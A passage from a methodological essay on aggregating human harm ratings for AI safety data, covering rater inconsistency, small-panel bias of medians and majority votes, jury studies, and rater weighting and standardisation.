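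Even the 17 flips need to be compared with the number that a random half of the raters would produce, which the paper doesn't report. Any half will disagree with the whole group about some prompts that are close to an even split. In a random half of 100 raters, the share who flag an evenly split prompt has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the 150 prompts ranged evenly from those that nobody flags to those that everybody flags, a random half would flip about six of them. If twice as many prompts were near an even split, which is plausible given how Li and colleagues chose them, it would flip about twelve.

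On these assumptions, chance would produce between a third and two-thirds of the 17 flips. Anyone with the ratings could replace this estimate with a measured one by splitting the raters at random a thousand times and counting the flips each time.

The flips also don't show that small panels are unstable, although Ghafouri and colleagues present them that way. They don't specify how they reduced the repeated draws to one label per prompt. If they took the most common label, panel size makes almost no difference, because over many draws panels of five most often produce the label that most of the pool would give. The flips would then reflect differences between the pools and would be little use for measuring how much panels of five differ from each other.

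### Strict raters can look consistent without being so

The gap between the halves is too large to be chance, but its meaning is less clear because a rater can also get a high ratio by carefully separating mild prompts from severe ones.

The table shows four invented raters. A third of the prompts they judge are mild and two-thirds are severe, and each theme contains either only mild prompts or only severe ones. Each rater would always give the same ratings if asked again.

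| Rater | Mild prompts: mean (SD) | Severe prompts: mean (SD) | Mean of all ratings | Variance of all ratings | Ratio for a severe theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 (5) | 90 (10) | 63.3 | 1,497 | 0.07 |
| F | 5 (5) | 45 (30) | 31.7 | 964 | 0.93 |
| G | 45 (25) | 72 (25) | 63.0 | 787 | 0.79 |
| H | 40 (25) | 55 (25) | 50.0 | 675 | 0.93 |

Rater E is strict and rates nearly every severe prompt at about 90. Rater F is more permissive but makes fine distinctions among the severe prompts, rating them from trivial to alarming. The ratio makes F look almost random and E look highly consistent, although both would give exactly the same ratings if they rated the prompts again.

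Real raters' ratios differ much less than E's and F's, and G and H are closer to the PluriHarms figures. G's and H's ratings vary by the same amount within every theme, and differ only in that G is stricter, especially about severe prompts. This widens the gap between G's mild and severe ratings, which raises G's overall variance and lowers its ratio. G's ratings average 13 points higher than H's, and G's ratio is 0.13 lower. In a group of raters whose ratios have a standard deviation of 0.09, the average ratios of the higher and lower halves would differ by about as much. The 13-point gap could therefore arise without any repeat inconsistency.

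PluriHarms gives some reason to expect this pattern. Raters largely agreed about harmless requests, giving the three benign prompts that Li and colleagues added as a check an average rating of 6.6. If nearly everyone rates harmless prompts near the bottom of the scale, strict raters can differ from permissive ones only by rating harmful prompts higher, which widens their range. Themes also differ in severity, since prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings. If every theme had the same mix of mild and severe prompts, the artefact would disappear, and everyone's ratio would be close to 1.

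All this shows that the artefact is possible, not that it explains the whole correlation. Some raters may well be both erratic and permissive.

Carelessness is a weaker explanation. If a rater's attentive ratings average 60 and the careless ones average 50, even answering every prompt carelessly would lower the average by only 10 points. A 13-point drop would require much lower careless ratings, for example because the software recorded an untouched slider as 0. In that case, 22% of the ratings would have to be careless.

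### Tests that existing ratings allow

Researchers could use the existing PluriHarms ratings to narrow down the explanations. For example, they could simulate raters with the same averages and response to severity as the real raters but no inconsistency. If the simulated raters' ratios also correlate at about −0.65 with their mean ratings, the published correlation is no evidence of a link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

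Another option is to replace the ratio. For each rater, we could plot every rating against the average that the other 99 people gave the same prompt, fit a line and measure the scatter around it. Raters E and F would both do well if they ranked prompts as most people do, because each rater's line can have its own level and slope. However, someone with unusual but settled views would show a lot of scatter. Ratings near the ends of the scale also have less room to scatter, so a strict rater would still have a small advantage.

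The clearest prompts can also help distinguish careless raters from permissive ones. Both groups should rate severe prompts lower than other people do, but careless raters should rate benign prompts higher, while permissive raters should rate them lower or the same. Li and colleagues included three benign prompts and three unambiguously harmful ones, which averaged 92. Comparing the two halves of the raters on these six prompts would take minutes, but would give only a rough answer because there are so few prompts.

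None of these tests observes inconsistency directly. For that, the same person has to judge the same thing twice.

### What reworded prompts show

The closest thing to a repeated prompt in PluriHarms is a pair of prompts that make the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent. Across these three pairs, 70.8% of raters' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

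| Subject of the pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Mean, first wording | Mean, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Manipulating boron levels in a nuclear reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

The overall 16.7% combines three different situations. Almost everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions near 0, where ratings have little room to vary. On the app pair, more than a fifth of the raters gave ratings over 30 points apart, but the two means are almost the same because the upward and downward differences about cancel. A large panel averages out this kind of inconsistency.

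The mean rating differed by 15 points between the two reactor prompts. One prompt asks for steps to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0, but raters as a group also rated the first as more harmful, and asking more people would not remove a reaction that so many of them share. A developer who used only the second wording would get a label 15 points lower for what is arguably the same request.

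The app pair also suggests that inconsistency is concentrated in a minority of judgements. Most people were fairly steady, but some changed their rating drastically. If the differences followed a bell curve with 22% of them beyond 30 points, only about 46% would be within 15 points, but 63% were.

Three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate reliably. One researcher also decided which pairs were equivalent, and others could disagree. One version of the app question rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for "detailed steps", so a thoughtful rater could score them differently.

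The prompts in the other four pairs differed in severity, and Ghafouri and colleagues decided which prompt in each pair should score higher. Raters reversed this order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The expected order is debatable for the self-injury pair, which had the most reversals, at 11.2%. One of its prompts adds that the user wants to avoid the risks, and the researchers expected this to lower the rating. But the PluriHarms instructions told raters to consider misuse regardless of the user's stated purpose, so a rater who followed them had no reason to rate that prompt lower.

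Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people with two reworded harm prompts. The survey is too small to add much, and its results are hard to reconcile because the average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, yet only about 13% of participants had a gap of 15 points or more.

The paper doesn't compare any of these gaps with how strict the raters were. That comparison would test the link more directly than the inconsistency ratio does, and the data for it already exist.

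### What true repeats show

The repeats in PRISM are exact, but its scores measure how much people liked a reply, not how harmful they found it. Ghafouri and colleagues began with 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, of which 136 differed by at least 15 points. Requiring the same prompt, reply and model left the 44 cases described earlier. They don't report how many exact repeats received matching scores, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

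Their wider search for similar prompts doesn't give an error rate either. About 55% of its pairs differed by at least 15 points, and this share was nearly the same for loosely related prompts as for identical ones. If these differences reflected inconsistency, they should become less common as the prompts become more alike. More likely, the search paired *different replies* to the same prompt, which people can reasonably score differently.

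The researchers also sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning scores with no real opinion behind them, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes. This pattern partly results from the coding method, because the coders considered the content when they assigned causes. It still suggests that repeating a greeting is a poor way to test a harm rater, since someone with no opinion about "Hello" may have a firm one about bomb-making instructions.

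### How many repeats, and at what cost

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't answer from memory. They estimate that each rater needs 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, five raters rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

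The percentage is misleading for shorter jobs, because someone who rates 150 prompts, as in PluriHarms, would see only 8 to 12 repeats. Giving all 100 raters 20 repeats would have added 2,000 ratings to the existing 15,000, an increase of 13%. Even so, the extra pay would have been at most about $220, before the platform's fees. The median rater earned $15 an hour and took 65 minutes over the whole task, including a long questionnaire, so each prompt took at most about 26 seconds.

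Twenty repeats are enough to identify a very erratic rater but not to rank ordinary ones. If a rater misses by more than 15 points on 20% of repeats in the long run, the rate in a set of 20 will often be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The link between consistency and strictness is easier to test, because the test uses all the raters at once. If the true correlation is −0.65 and imprecise individual scores weaken it to −0.4, the weakened correlation would still be about four standard errors from zero with 100 raters.

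This test works better when it repeats prompts that most people rate near the middle of the scale, because strict and permissive raters then have more room to vary. A strict rater who gives a prompt 98 both times may be consistent, or may have had little room to go higher.

Reworded prompts take more effort than repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing second versions for 10–15% of items and estimate two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs. That is at most 15 seconds per pair, which seems far too little given how debatable their own pairs are. The same person has to rate both versions to show whether an individual is consistent. If different people rate each version, the comparison shows whether the wording changes the panel's average.

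A developer also needs to decide how large a difference counts as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating differences of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale as consistent and more than 30 as inconsistent. Alternatively, they propose basing the threshold on how much people vary on clear-cut items. That threshold would be too strict for harm ratings, since clear-cut items sit at the ends of the scale, where ratings vary least.

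### Drift during a session

Repeat ratings can also show whether a rater's standard changes over time. A rater whose second ratings are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the first is inconsistent, but one whose second ratings are mostly lower has become more permissive, perhaps through fatigue or because the material no longer shocks them. Keeping the sign of each change is useful because an average of absolute changes would hide this distinction.

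Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing for changes of this kind. They are concerned that long exposure to distressing material alters what raters reward, and that people working for the same vendor on the same schedule may change together. They suggest that a worker's strain may carry over from safety labelling to other tasks, or may come from distressing prompts in the current task.

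Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model resembles the mixture formula. If 20% of judgements come from raters in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of reply, the overall preference shifts by 3 points however many people take part. Shared conditions among raters also make the average less precise. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average is only as precise as one from about 48 independent raters. These inputs are illustrative, and they note that no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

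The proposal is a hypothesis without rater data. Its planned pilot would test the replies of three versions of a language model for signs of altered preferences, which can't show whether any rater changed. The proposal's suggested log checks are more useful to someone collecting harm ratings. They cover whether ratings drift within a session or change after a run of disturbing prompts, and whether many raters shift at once when the guidelines change.

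It is also uncertain whether any drift in harm ratings would be up or down. Repeated exposure might numb people, but in PluriHarms, people who reported more experience of toxicity online gave higher harm ratings. That comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show how one person's ratings change over an hour.

PluriHarms could directly test whether ratings drift as raters work through the prompts, if its records include the position of each rating. Every rater saw the prompts in a different random order, so the average rating should stay flat from the first prompt to the last unless people drift. If an individual's ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, comparing everyone's first 50 prompts with their last 50 would estimate the drift with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Random order also spreads any drift evenly over the prompts, so it can't make one theme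 look safer than another. If a production team sends out all its self-harm prompts at the end of a shift, drift could bias the ratings for that theme.

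## Choosing a summary for skewed ratings and small panels

Suppose 70% of the intended population would rate a prompt 10 and the other 30% would rate it 90. All are attentive and would give the same rating if asked again. The developer still needs a single label, and usually has to estimate it from three to five raters.

### What each summary estimates

| Summary | Population value | Question it answers |
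|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34 | How much harm do people see on average, if every point on the scale counts equally? |
| Median | 10 | Which rating is in the middle when all the ratings are in order? |
| Share flagging | 30% | How likely is a random person to rate the prompt 50 or more? |
| Majority | safe | Which label would more than half of people give? |

The mean (34) is higher than the median (10) because the ratings are skewed. If a developer had to guess a random person's rating, guessing the mean would give the smallest average squared error, and guessing the median would give the smallest average absolute error.

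The mean suits a developer who treats points as amounts of harm, so that one rating of 90 adds as much as nine ratings of 10. It also responds to severity. If the alarmed raters chose 100 instead of 90, the mean would rise from 34 to 37, while the other three summaries would stay the same. Its drawback here is that no rater gave the prompt a 34.

The median uses only the order of the ratings, so it is a reasonable choice if the points on the scale aren't evenly spaced or if extreme ratings are probably mistakes. When raters split between two scores, the smaller group has no effect on the median until it reaches half. If the scores were 10 and 90 and the share of people choosing 90 rose from 49% to 51%, the median would jump from 10 to 90, while the mean would rise by less than two points.

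The share of raters who flag a response suits a developer who wants the reward model to learn how divided people are rather than how severe they think the harm is. This share depends on the cut-off at which a rating counts as a flag, which should reflect how serious misses and false alarms are.

A majority vote is easiest to defend when the question has a right answer and each rater is more likely than not to find it. If a prompt is safe and 70% of people can tell, a majority of five independent raters is right 84% of the time. But if a prompt is harmful in a way that only 30% of people recognize, such as a request in drug slang, the majority catches it 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rater.

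### Drawing a small panel

The table shows every result that five random raters can produce for the example prompt.

| Raters who choose 90 | Share of panels | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 10 | 10 | safe |
| 1 | 36.0% | 26 | 10 | safe |
| 2 | 30.9% | 42 | 10 | safe |
| 3 | 13.2% | 58 | 90 | harmful |
| 4 | 2.8% | 74 | 90 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.2% | 90 | 90 | harmful |

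A majority calls the prompt harmful in 16.3% of five-rater panels and 21.6% of three-rater panels. Two separate panels of five would therefore give it different labels 27% of the time, and two panels of three 34% of the time, even if every rater is careful and consistent.

If 30% of people would flag a prompt, nobody flags it in 34.3% of three-rater panels and 16.8% of five-rater panels. A unanimous "safe" from three raters is therefore weak evidence that the population agrees. A panel needs seven raters to have at least a 90% chance of including someone who would flag the prompt, or 22 raters if only 10% of people would flag it.

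Panels with an even number of raters can tie. On this prompt, four raters split two against two 26% of the time. The share of panels that label it harmful is 35% if ties count as harmful and 8% if they count as safe. The tie rule can easily be a software default that nobody chose, and here it matters more than the choice between three raters and five.

Applying a cut-off of 50 to the mean gives the same labels as a majority vote here, but only because 10 and 90 are equally far from 50. If alarmed raters chose 60 instead of 90, the mean would reach 50 only when at least four of the five raters were alarmed. The mean would then give a harmful label in 3% of panels, while a majority vote would still give one in 16%.

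### Medians of small panels

The median of a five-rater panel averages about 23 (10 + 80 × 0.163), although the population median is 10. The panel median is 90 in about 16% of panels and 10 in the rest, so no low errors offset the high ones.

Miller described this effect in 1988 for reaction times, which are skewed because some responses are very slow. Rousselet and Wilcox (2020), in *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions*, repeat his simulations and quote his explanation. A sample median is as likely to fall at the 40th percentile of the population as at the 60th. If the distribution has a long upper tail, the 60th percentile is further from the population median than the 40th is, so the overestimates are larger than the underestimates.

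Miller used 12 distributions with the same mean, 600 milliseconds, but different amounts of skew. In Rousselet and Wilcox's version, the most skewed distribution had a median of 509 milliseconds. Its sample medians were too high by an average of 41 milliseconds in samples of four observations, 18 in samples of ten and 1 in samples of 100. For the least skewed distribution, the average error was 2 milliseconds in samples of four.

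The median of a one-person panel is that person's rating, so over many such panels the medians average 34, the population mean. As panels grow, the average median moves toward the population median. It is 27 with three raters, 23 with five and 14 with fifteen.

Miller warned researchers not to compare medians between conditions with different numbers of observations. A developer might break this rule by sending self-harm prompts to five raters and everything else to three. Two prompts that divide the population in the same way would then get medians that differ by four points on average.

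Rousselet and Wilcox object that a bootstrap can correct the bias. The researcher draws many new samples from the original observations, with replacement, and takes the median of each. The average of these medians minus the original median is an estimate of the bias, which the researcher then subtracts from the original median. In their simulations, this worked well with about ten or more observations, but not with the smallest samples.

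Correcting the median works badly when a panel's five harm ratings fall into two clusters. The corrected median is −15 for a panel with two ratings of 90 and three of 10, and 115 for a panel with three ratings of 90 and two of 10, so some labels fall outside the rating scale. Averaged over all panels, the correction lowers the median from 23 to 17, which is still 7 points too high.

Rousselet and Wilcox also question whether the average error is the right criterion. In the example, 84% of five-rater panels give exactly the right median. Someone with a single prompt to label might reasonably prefer the median to a method whose errors cancel only over many prompts. But a developer who labels thousands of prompts will also get the 80-point errors, which are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

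### Means of small panels

The mean of a five-rater panel is correct on average, at 34, but 53% of panels have a mean of 10 or 26, both of which are too low.

Stronger skew makes this more obvious. If 10% of people would rate a prompt 90 and the rest would rate it 10, the population mean is 18. In 59% of five-rater panels, nobody gives a 90 and the panel mean is 10. In another 33%, one person does and the mean is 26. In the remaining 8%, the mean is 42 or more. The panel mean is unbiased because overestimates are less common but larger on average, yet for any one prompt like this it will usually be too low.

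The pattern reverses when most people see severe harm, and the median exceeds the mean. If 70% of the population rates a prompt 90 and 30% rates it 10, the mean is 66 and the median is 90. Across five-rater panels, the median averages 77, and the majority wrongly calls the prompt safe in 16.3% of panels. If 90% of people rate the prompt 90 and the rest rate it 10, the population mean is 82, but in 59% of five-rater panels all five raters choose 90, so the panel mean is 90.

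Small panels therefore pull medians towards the middle of the scale from both ends. The two prompts with 70–30 splits have population medians 80 points apart, but their five-rater medians are only 54 points apart on average. Careless raters shrink differences in a similar way, so shrinkage alone doesn't show that anyone was careless.

The median is also less stable than the mean when ratings form two clusters. For the original prompt, the standard deviation across five-rater panels is 16 points for the mean and 30 for the median. Medians are more robust when there are a few stray values, but here the second cluster is 30% of the population. Keeping only the three most similar ratings, as the HelpSteer datasets do, gives the same labels as the median in this example.

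### Majority votes on hateful and offensive posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where raters disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 of the test posts. In 405 of those 950 (42.6%), the raters split between hate speech and offensive, with none choosing normal.

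The paper's abstract describes the 42.6% as a share of all disagreement in HateXplain, but it comes from the test set. The concentration is fairly modest, because each of the three pairs of labels would account for about a third of disagreement if it were spread evenly. The accompanying significance test checks whether the rate of disagreement depends on the post's label, not whether disagreement is concentrated in one pair. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. The higher rate for "offensive" is not surprising, because it lies between the other two labels and raters can confuse it with either.

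How much the 405 posts matter depends on which label the developer needs. All three raters agreed if hateful and offensive posts both count as harmful, but if the developer blocks only hate speech, each label depended on a single vote.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the raters mostly understood the posts but drew the line in different places. This can be checked because raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of cases where two raters labeled a boundary post differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Careless raters would probably overlap less, although a short post with one slur may contain little else to highlight. Three raters per post are too few to tell how a larger group would split.

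They then trained three classifiers from BERT, an older and fairly small language model. They trained one on majority labels and another on the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged those outputs.

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers on boundary posts |
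|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Individual raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Accuracy on unanimous and disputed posts can differ even when a classifier makes no mistakes about the population, because the majority of three raters is unstable. If the population splits 70–30 on each prompt, a classifier that always gives the population's majority label would match 93% of unanimous three-rater panels and 70% of divided ones, a gap of 23 points. Muhumuza and colleagues also measured accuracy against the majority of three raters, and they treat their gap of 22 points or more as a failure that none of the training methods repaired.

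Real posts have a mixture of splits and three possible labels, so the two gaps are similar partly by luck, though some gap is inevitable with small panels. The confidence figures are better evidence against majority labels, because the classifier trained on majority labels was much more certain when it was wrong. Accuracy against a majority label also doesn't measure whether the second classifier correctly predicted that raters would split two to one.

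### Simulated juries

In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) used simulated panels to test how stable group judgements are. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and described ten lawsuits by injured customers against companies, in a total of 28 versions. Each person judged ten cases. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how severely to punish it on the same scale, and a third set punitive damages in dollars, with no upper limit.

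To simulate a jury, the researchers drew 12 answers to a case at random and took the median as the verdict. They did this for all 28 cases, repeated the process with new juries and correlated the two sets of verdicts. A high correlation means that the verdicts depend mainly on the case rather than on who was on the jury.

| Judgement | 5 people (estimate) | 12 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
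| Outrage, 0–6 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0–6 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Damages in dollars | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The estimates for five people use the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the number of raters. The formula applies to means, so these figures are approximate.

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agreed about which companies deserved punishment but chose very different sums. In the case with the highest awards, the typical simulated jury set damages of $2 million, but 95% of juries fell between $500,000 and $15 million. The paper treats this spread as typical of scales with no upper limit. Juries that rated punishment even predicted the whole sample's median award better (a correlation of 0.77) than juries that set awards (0.69).

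When Sunstein and colleagues used means instead of medians, the dollar awards became even less predictable, because one juror can name an enormous sum. On the two bounded scales, using means or medians made little difference. A 0–100 harm slider is also bounded, which limits how far a single rater can shift the mean.

The high correlations on the bounded scales are limited evidence that panels agree, partly because the cases differed so much. Average punishment ratings ranged from 0.5 for the mildest case to 5.1 for the most serious, so the order of the cases was easy to agree on. Panels would agree less about PluriHarms prompts, most of which are borderline. A correlation also doesn't measure the level of the ratings, so two juries could rank the cases identically but put the same case on different sides of a cut-off.

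A developer might ask raters to discuss a disputed item, as real juries do. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested the effects of discussion in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* They formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members, from 3,048 people in Phoenix. Each person recorded a private judgement before their jury spent up to 30 minutes agreeing on a verdict.

Discussion moved the juries' verdicts away from the median of their members' individual judgments. On a punishment scale from 0 to 8, it lowered the average for the five mildest cases from 1.84 to 1.54 and raised it for the five most serious from 5.06 to 5.36. The effect on dollar awards was much larger. For the five cases with the highest awards, the median averaged $750,000 for individuals and $3.7 million for juries. In 21% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written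 down before the discussion.

Discussion can therefore produce a label that none of the raters would have chosen, so a developer who allows discussion should keep the ratings made before it. The experiment doesn't show whether the more extreme verdicts were worse, because the cases had no correct answer. Exxon funded both projects. The researchers accept sole responsibility for their conclusions, but large companies have an interest in evidence that jury awards are erratic.

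### Rating borderline prompts again

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students label 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. The researchers chose difficult prompts, for which the average probability of harm across three classifiers was between 35% and 65%. The students rated the prompts on a four-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to safe or harmful.

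The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Because these changes mostly offset each other, the overall share of harmful prompts rose by only about three percentage points, and a developer who compared only the totals would have missed most of the changes.

The original labels came from a different process, and most prompts had only one student rater, so this is not a second draw from the same panel. Agreement between students can still be used to estimate how many labels would have changed with a different student. On the 225 prompts with more than one student, their safe-or-harmful labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. If about half the labels were harmful, two students disagreed about 22% of the time. Much of the 27.5% could therefore reflect the use of a single rater on borderline prompts.

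Some of it probably reflects a consistent difference from the original labels. Among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. Training on the students' labels instead of the originals, with nothing else changed, also raised a classifier's average F1 score slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines how many harmful prompts the classifier catches with how often its flags are right.

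### More prompts or more raters

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between rating more prompts and using more raters for each one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this choice for tests that compare two AI models. They simulated human ratings by repeatedly resampling items and raters from existing datasets. They generated model A's answers the same way, and model B's were the same except for a fixed share replaced with random answers. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably show A to be better.

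The table gives the results when 30% of B's answers were random. The second-to-last column shows whether each model matches the most common human label, and the last column shows how closely it matches the full distribution of human labels.

| Dataset and resampling | Most common label | Distribution of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, same raters for every item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
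| DICES-350, new raters for each item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries), new raters for each item | 10,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity (social media comments), new raters for each item | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |
| Toxicity, same raters for each batch of 20 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

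On DICES-350 and D3code, 40 to 100 raters per item worked best, far more than the usual three to five. Comparing distributions needed a much smaller budget than comparing majority labels, which discard most of the information in a large panel's ratings.

The Toxicity results seem to favour one rater per item when the measure is the most common label. But when Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 down to five raters, its results began to look like Toxicity's. They suggest that the small number of raters in both sets may explain the pattern. Resampling five people's ratings can't reproduce opinions that none of the five held, so a developer with five ratings per item can't use this method to learn whether 50 would have been better.

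These numbers don't transfer directly to training. With 100 raters per conversation, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. Ten can be enough to detect that many of a model's answers are random, but a reward model trained on them would learn almost nothing about harm in general.

For training labels, the example prompt gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The table assumes that every prompt has the same 70–30 split.

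| Raters per prompt | Prompts from 10,000 ratings | Majority labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 16.3% |
| 9 | 1,111 | 9.9% |
| 15 | 667 | 5.0% |
| 21 | 476 | 2.6% |

With a fixed number of ratings, going from one rater per prompt to five roughly halves the error rate but covers only a fifth as many prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much wrong labels harm the reward model. Using the same panel size for every prompt wastes ratings. If 5% of people would dissent, the majority of three raters is already right 99% of the time. If 45% would dissent, the majority is wrong 41% of the time with five raters and still 32% of the time with 21.

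A developer who uses the majority vote of five raters can collect fewer ratings without changing any label. If the first three raters agree, two more can't change the majority, so the developer can stop there. This takes 4.3 ratings on average instead of 5 on the example prompt, and 3.3 on a prompt where 5% of raters dissent.

Stopping after three matching ratings also biases the mean and the share of flags, because some of the panels it cuts short would have gained a dissenter. On the example prompt, the average share of flags falls from 30% to 26.6%, and the average mean falls from 34 to 31.3. A developer who wants those summaries should set the panel size without looking at the first ratings.

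### Errors that every rater shares

If a pool's average rating for a prompt is off by *b*, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, the mean of *K* independent ratings has an average squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*K*

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows, so extra raters don't remove a bias that the whole pool shares.

Suppose 60% of the intended population would rate the prompt 90, but only 30% of the people who work for the developer's vendor would. The population mean is 58 and the vendor's mean is 34, so *b* is 24 points. With five raters, the typical error (the square root of the expression above) is 29 points. With 100 raters, it falls only to 24 points.

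A larger panel can make majority labels less accurate. The population's majority label is "harmful", but one rater from the vendor gives that label only 30% of the time, a panel of five 16% of the time, and a panel of 21 less than 3% of the time. Two panels of 21 would agree with each other about 95% of the time, so a repeatability check would give excellent results.

A milder version of this problem arises when the same few people rate everything. Rater levels in PluriHarms appear to have a standard deviation of about 14 points. A fixed panel of five raters from such a group would typically shift every label by about 6 points (14 ÷ √5), and adding prompts wouldn't reduce that shift. In the Toxicity data, Pandita and colleagues needed two to five times as many ratings once they accounted for the same raters judging whole batches of comments.

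If each prompt gets a different combination of raters, most of that 6-point shift becomes random error, which averages out over many prompts. But two equally harmful prompts can then get different labels because one had stricter raters. A developer can correct for that only if they record which rater gave each rating.

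## Correcting for raters by filtering, weighting and modelling

A developer who knows which rater gave each rating can drop some raters, weight them unequally, rescale their ratings or model how each person rates. The methods lower in the table correct more kinds of error but require more assumptions.

| Correction | Assumption | Data needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding inconsistent raters | people who contradict themselves on repeats are unreliable elsewhere too | 15–20 repeats per rater | the average label shifts after the exclusion |
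| Weighting by reliability | raters aim at the same value and differ only in precision | enough repeats to estimate each rater's error | weighted means are consistently higher or lower than plain ones |
| Standardising | raters saw equally severe sets of prompts | many ratings per rater, on the same or random prompts | two raters' standard scores for shared prompts differ in one direction |
| Models of rater error | every item has one correct class | several raters per item and many items per rater | raters make the same "errors" on the same items |
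| Latent-severity models | harm lies on one scale, and each rater's strictness is constant | shared items that link all the raters | a rater is strict on one theme and permissive on another |

### Excluding raters who contradict themselves

Let *q* be the share of repeated prompts on which a rater's two ratings differ by more than 15 points. The developer sets a limit, drops every rater whose *q* exceeds it and averages the remaining ratings with equal weight.

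With 20 repeats per rater, this filter is rough. If the developer drops anyone who misses on six or more, they lose 20% of the raters whose long-run miss rate is 20% and keep 13% of those whose rate is 40%.

The 15-point limit is partly conventional. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead ask how large a difference would change the training signal. With a cut-off of 50, a move from 45 to 55 changes a rater's verdict, but a larger move from 10 to 40 doesn't.

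They recommend exclusion mainly when the problem is confined to identifiable raters or items, and in PluriHarms it doesn't seem to be. Its median rater gave ratings at least 15 points apart on 37% of the similar prompt pairs they judged. Some of those gaps are probably justified, since four of the seven pairs differ in severity, but inconsistency still seems too common to come from only a few raters. Exclusion can also shift the average rating, as it would in PluriHarms, so a developer should compare the averages before and after.

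### Weighting by reliability

Weighting keeps everyone but listens more to the steadier raters. If *r* is a rater's rating and *w* is that rater's weight, the label is

Σ*wr* / Σ*w*

A rater's usual weight is 1/*s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the rater's error, estimated from repeated ratings. These weights give the most precise weighted average if all the raters aim at the same value and their errors are independent.

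Harm raters often don't aim at the same value. In the self-harm example, suppose the two people who gave 85 and 100 each have an *s* of 10, and the other three each have an *s* of 20. Each of the first two then gets four times the weight of each of the others, and the label rises from 51 to 74. This improves the label if the five share one view and differ only in care. If they hold different views, the developer has given two people 73% of the total weight because they are sure of themselves.

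*Judging the Judges* (2026) both weights and filters the scores of AI judges. The training method samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces each answer according to how its reward compares with the group's average. Inverse-variance weighting gives less weight to judges that are less certain of their scores. The filter measures the gap between the highest and lowest judges' scores as a fraction of the scale. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the answer gets the average reward of the answers that passed, so it has no influence on training.

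The first step concerns a judge's uncertainty about its own score, and the second concerns disagreement between judges. If only one of two judges recognizes that an answer is harmful, the second step can prevent training from discouraging that answer.

### Standardising each rater's scores

Standardising replaces each rating with its distance from that rater's own average:

*z* = (*r* − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

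The developer then averages the standard scores for each prompt. If everyone rated the same prompts, this removes differences between raters in level and spread. It goes wrong when raters saw different prompts, because a rater's average then depends on the prompts as well as on the rater.

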